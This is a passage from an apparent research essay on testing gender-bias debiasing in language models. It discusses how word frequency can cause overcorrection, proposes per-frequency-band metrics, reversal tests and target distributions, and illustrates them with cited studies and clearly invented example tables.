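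UlizaLlama3, one of the eight models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, offers more direct evidence of what happens when a developer adds feminine text. It is a Swahili model fine-tuned largely on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only model whose scripts and other media leaned more feminine than its direct answers, by 0.26 on a scale from −2 to 2. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying architecture, shifted 0.75 towards men. This suggests that feminine fine-tuning text can create a feminine lean, but the two models also differ in language and country, and the 0.26 shift is only borderline significant.

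Few studies have tested deliberate debiasing in this way. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compares three models before and after training aimed at gender bias. Their average accuracy on a bias test rose by 14.5%, 7.6% and 3.7%, and accuracy also improved for characteristics other than gender. But accuracy measures only how often a model was right, not whether its remaining errors had shifted from favoring men to favoring women.

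None of these studies compares common and rare words, and there seems to be no published test of overcorrection that does. Gadhia and colleagues left out occupations with fewer than 500 mentions in the fine-tuning examples, although adding a fixed number of examples should overcorrect rare words most. The link between word frequency and overcorrection is therefore a reasonable prediction that lacks direct evidence.

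### Harm or counterweight?

A feminine lean in fiction could be a fair counterweight to older media. Kazemi and colleagues cite research showing that about 75% of characters in film and television are male. If 30% of the characters in AI-written stories were male, those stories would have to make up more than half of all stories before female characters outnumbered male ones overall. Chen and colleagues accept that more female characters could challenge stereotypes in fields where men have dominated.

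They also worry that the lean could create new stereotypes and misrepresent the workforce. But it isn't obvious that models should match the workforce either. Gadhia and colleagues use labor statistics only as a reference point and don't think models should have to match them. GenderBench treats a large imbalance in either direction as harmful, which Pikuliak describes as an egalitarian choice. Kazemi and colleagues argue that tuning a model to local views repeats patterns that people may be trying to change, while tuning it to be balanced imposes its developers' values. They think the choice belongs to policymakers, the people who use the model and the communities it affects.

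Su and colleagues argue that whether a model should consider gender depends on the task. An urban planner shouldn't choose a facility because of the residents' gender, but a market researcher describing a beauty salon's typical customers should mention that most are women. The models they tested did badly at both kinds of task. The models' descriptions of users matched real gender patterns in at most 20% of cases, mostly because they left gender out.

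Using a feminine bias to offset male overrepresentation is much harder to justify when a model makes decisions about people. The excess of male characters in films does not compensate a man who loses a job to an equally qualified woman. Fulgu and Capraro found that GPT-4 rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman. The difference did not appear for torture, or when they asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations. They conclude that developers need to manage inclusion efforts carefully to avoid unintended discrimination.

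Even in fiction, raising the share of women everywhere is a poor way to fight stereotypes. If the odds rise by the factor of 3.14 from the OLMo test, an occupation with 5% women goes to 14%, and one with 80% goes to 93%. There are more female mechanics but far fewer male nurses, which strengthens the idea that caring for people is women's work. A fair counterweight would need to add men to nursing as well as women to engineering, so it would have to change how occupations rank by their share of women, not only raise the overall share.

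## How should a debiasing method be tested when frequency matters?

A debiasing method can bring the average association score of a vocabulary to zero and still leave frequent words masculine and make rare words feminine. A test therefore has to look at common and rare words separately. It also has to check what the model writes, because vectors can change without the text changing. The earlier findings suggest this procedure:

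1. Sort the target words into frequency bands that don't overlap.
2. In each band, report the mean score, the mean size of the scores regardless of sign, and the rank correlation between the words' scores before and after debiasing.
3. If the model can be retrained, subtract the scores from a shuffled corpus. If the text is public, add a score based on counts.
4. If the model is closed, compare masculine and feminine words of similar frequency.
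5. Reverse the gendered words in each test item and score it again.
6. Compare generated text with a target chosen in advance.

No published study of debiasing seems to have done all of this.

### Three figures for each band

The table shows twelve invented words, four in each band. A rank correlation of 1 means debiasing kept the words in the same order from most masculine to most feminine, and −1 means it reversed the order.

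| Band | Scores before | Scores after | Mean score | Mean size | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | −0.12, −0.08, −0.04, 0 | −0.11, −0.07, −0.03, +0.01 | −0.06 → −0.05 | 0.06 → 0.055 | 1 |
| Middle | −0.16, −0.10, −0.04, +0.06 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, +0.02 | −0.06 → −0.01 | 0.09 → 0.02 | 1 |
| Rare | −0.20, −0.12, −0.04, +0.12 | +0.10, +0.02, +0.04, +0.08 | −0.06 → +0.06 | 0.12 → 0.06 | −0.2 |
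| All twelve | | | −0.06 → 0 | 0.09 → 0.045 | 0.24 |

In the bottom row, the frequent words have hardly changed and all the rare words are now feminine. The method still looks successful overall, because the mean score falls to zero and the mean size halves. The mean score in each band shows the problem, but the mean size doesn't, because it also halves in the rare band, where three of the four words changed direction.

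Nested groups would hide the problem too. The mean score after debiasing is −0.05 for the four most frequent words, −0.03 for the top eight and 0 for all twelve. None of these means is feminine, so a reader would conclude that the method had slightly undercorrected.

The mean size is still necessary, because scores of −0.20 and +0.20 in a band average to zero. The rank correlation shows whether the old stereotypes survive, but it has to be read alongside the mean size. In the middle band, a correlation of 1 is fairly harmless because the remaining scores are tiny. A strongly negative correlation with large scores would mean the method had reversed the stereotypes.

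Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used similar figures to study how prompting affects bias. For 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose the occupation when the sentence contained a masculine pronoun rather than a feminine one. They also averaged the sizes of these differences, so that opposite biases would not cancel out. In Llama 3 70B, the average fell from 22% to 10% when they put the task as a question instead of using plain next-word prediction. But the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.94 between the two sets of scores in all four models.

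Four words per band are far too few for a reliable test. If scores in a band have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error of the mean is 0.08 / √4 = 0.04 with four words and 0.008 with a hundred. Valentini and colleagues used nine bands, each starting at about 3.2 times the frequency of the one before, and the smallest band had 117 words.

An average can hide differences between occupations as well as the effects of word frequency. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that four models slightly overrepresented women on average across 41 occupations, but overrepresented men in jobs such as truck driver and electrician. A test should therefore also report results for individual occupations.

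### Separating the method from the measure

Since frequent words lean masculine even in shuffled text, a perfect debiasing method might not bring their scores to zero. Subtracting the scores from a shuffled corpus helps, but the test needs one baseline before debiasing and another after it. Swapping gendered words, for example, makes *he* and *she* equally common, which changes the baseline as well. These scores for a band of frequent words are invented:

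| | Original text | Shuffled text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before swapping | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| After swapping | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

The plain score falls by two thirds, but only because the reference words are now equally common. If the same baseline of −0.04 were used for both scores, the second difference would be +0.02, and the method would seem to have overcorrected. For a method that edits vectors, such as Hard Debias, the second baseline should come from applying the same edit to vectors trained on shuffled text. Subtracting a baseline is valid only if the effects of frequency and meaning are additive, which is doubtful, so it is safer to report the plain scores as well.

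A PMI score avoids this artefact but is unreliable for rare words. If a word never occurs near a feminine reference word, the logarithm is undefined, so Valentini and colleagues add a small constant of 0.01. The score can then depend more on the constant than on the data. Suppose a word has no feminine and five masculine neighbors, and the corpus has as many word positions near feminine reference words as near masculine ones. The score is log(0.01 / 5.01) ≈ −6.2 with a constant of 0.01, but log(1 / 6) ≈ −1.8 with a constant of 1. A few such words could dominate the mean score in a band of rare words, so the median would be better there.

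### Matching words in closed models

For a closed model, a tester can instead pair masculine and feminine words that are about equally common in a public corpus, perhaps *engineer* with *nurse* and *glazier* with *milliner*. If debiasing changes the rare pairs much more than the common ones, its effect probably depends on frequency. The test needs many pairs, because *glazier* and *engineer* differ in more than frequency.

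It also helps to include rare words with no gender association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used a similar control with Chilean surnames. Upper-class surnames are often rare, so a model might treat them differently only because they are unusual. The study compared ten upper-class surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones that have no particular status. All eight models associated the upper-class surnames with high status more strongly than they did the rare ones, so rarity alone doesn't explain the association. The same design would show whether a rare masculine word becomes feminine because of its meaning or because the debiasing method makes all rare words more feminine.

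### Reversing the gendered words

A debiasing method should work equally well in both directions. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, tested this by reversing the gendered words in their test items. Their method trains small networks to change a few of a model's weights, so that the model gives a stereotypical sentence and its opposite the same probability. One example is "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", with *determined* in place of *soft* as the alternative. The training loss is

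loss = KL(stereotypical ‖ opposite) + KL(opposite ‖ stereotypical)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping the sentences doesn't change it, so a reversed stereotype is penalized as much as the original. Methods that only make stereotypes less likely don't penalize this reversal. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, warn that such methods can cause "bias inversion", and add a penalty on the squared gap between the two probabilities.

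For the reversal test, Xu and colleagues swapped *girls* and *boys* and switched the labels, so that "Boys tend to be more determined than girls" became the stereotypical sentence. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotypical sentence (ideally 50%).

| Model | Original items, before | Reversed items, before | Original items, after | Reversed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
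| GPT-2 medium | 65.6% | 47.8% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3% | 43.1% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 49.4% |

The method passes the test. With 253 items, chance alone can move a score by about 6 points either way, so every score after debiasing is consistent with 50%.

The scores before debiasing are more surprising. The models seem strongly stereotyped on the original items but not on the reversed ones. One explanation is that they often prefer a particular word whoever the sentence is about. A model that always preferred *soft* to *determined* would follow the stereotype about girls and contradict the one about boys. As a rough approximation, the two effects can be separated:

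gender effect = (original score + reversed score) / 2 − 50

word effect = (original score − reversed score) / 2

For Llama 3 8B, the gender effect is 9 points and the word effect is 13, so more than half of the apparent stereotype is unrelated to gender. The word effect is larger than the gender effect in the other three models too. Word frequency is one possible reason, since models tend to give common words higher probabilities. Sorting the items by the frequency of the two competing words would test this.

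Xu and colleagues also replaced words such as *soft* with synonyms and concluded that debiasing generally carries over to them. But the models scored 45% to 53% on these items before debiasing, so there was little bias to remove. After debiasing, Mistral's score rose from 48% to 58%. Synonyms often differ in frequency from the words they replace, which might explain why the models initially showed much less bias on them.

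A debiasing method could make a model write about women far too often and still pass the reversal test. Both sentences in an item contain the same gendered words, so the test never compares the probability of *girls* with that of *boys*. Detecting this problem requires a test in which the model's output determines the gender.

### From scores to generated text

Good association scores don't guarantee good output. Abdullah X cites a comparison of hundreds of models by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which found no reliable correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in applications. The surname study found something similar. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for upper-class names than for common names, but treated the two almost identically in decisions such as hiring. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions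 was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the study concerns class, not gender. Still, it shows that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions.

Other studies, however, did find links between different measures of bias. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) found that a measure based on internal representations correlated positively with measures of output in two Gemma 2 models, though some correlations were as weak as 0.26. Arzaghi and colleagues reduced gender bias in three models' answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In most settings, the models then made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed one kind of bias and observed the effect on the other. However, they changed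 answer probabilities, not similarities between word vectors. Sivakumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94, but it was between two measures of a model's choices, so it doesn't involve word vectors either.

Association scores are useful for finding where a method goes wrong, but only generated text can show whether it works in use. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2025) offers a good basis for such a test, OccuGender. It puts each of 40 occupations into each of 50 prompts, so the wording can't favor particular occupations. It then adds up the probabilities of masculine, feminine and other answers, including *they*. OccuGender uses occupations with a high share of women or men, but a tester could also choose equal numbers of occupations with common and rare names.

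A prompt that is recognizable as a test of gender bias may change how the model behaves, and therefore the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) checks for this with four versions of each prompt, which vary in whether they refer to gender and whether they include an instruction. A debiasing method needs to work even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

Tests that use longer texts also need a reliable way to identify a character's gender. In the OLMo 3 study by Gadhia and colleagues, 15.9% of the stories with a stated gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so counting *he* and *she* would have missed them. A classifier matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories and chose the opposite one in 5.5%.

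Equal numbers of women and men don't guarantee equal treatment either. When the prompt stated the character's gender, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's after every stage of further training, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and not statistically significant after the later ones.

### Choosing the target

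Whether a result is an overcorrection depends on the target. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as the distance between a model's output and a desired distribution, which can be an equal split or the real-world distribution. A third possible target is for the model to assign a gender only when the prompt gives one.

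Suppose a model writes about women in 10% of its stories about software developers and 98% of its stories about dental assistants, and debiasing changes both shares to 50%. In the United States, women make up 21% of software developers, according to *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026), and 92% of dental assistants, according to Shrestha and Srinivasan.

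| Target | Software developers | Dental assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | corrected | corrected |
| Real-world shares | overcorrected, from 11 points too few women to 29 too many | overcorrected, from 6 points too many women to 42 too few |
| No gender unless stated | not corrected, since every character still has a gender | not corrected, for the same reason |

Shrestha and Srinivasan report a real case of this. The chat models they tested showed no bias when measured against an equal split but notable bias when measured against the real shares. Part of this may come from their measure, which compares the losses of whole sentences. If the loss is averaged over the words, as is common, the averaging greatly shrinks the effect of a difference in a single word. In an eight-word sentence where *he* is ten times as likely as *she*, the measure would give a split of about 57% to 43%.

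Their distance also ignores direction. For a target share t and a model's share p, it is

distance = ½ × [t log(t / p) + (1 − t) log((1 − t) / (1 − p))]

With a target of 21% women, the distance is 0.026 if the model's share is about 10% and 0.023 if it is about 35%. A method that raised the share from 10% to 35% would therefore appear to improve the model slightly, although the model went from too few women to too many. A test should always report the signed difference as well.

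Even a test for an equal split should allow a reasonable margin. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equal only if exactly 12 of its 24 stories are about women. With the study's method, Claude met this standard for 21 of 25 occupations. But a model that chose each character's gender by a fair coin toss would meet it only 16% of the time, and its count would often fall anywhere from 7 to 17. Requiring an exact count favors models that balance a batch of stories, which doesn't help users who each ask for one.

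Aiming for text that leaves gender out avoids the choice between equal and real-world gender shares, but current models rarely write this way. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that 22 models underused *they* in sentences about occupations. This aim also needs an exception for gender that the source text states. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) proposes a method that removes stereotypes but keeps factual gender, which a translation program needs.

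Real-world shares are of limited use for testing the effect of frequency because labor statistics cover occupations but not words like *lantern*. Shrestha and Srinivasan also included only occupations with at least 50,000 workers, so their list probably leaves out many of the rare job titles for which overcorrection is most likely.
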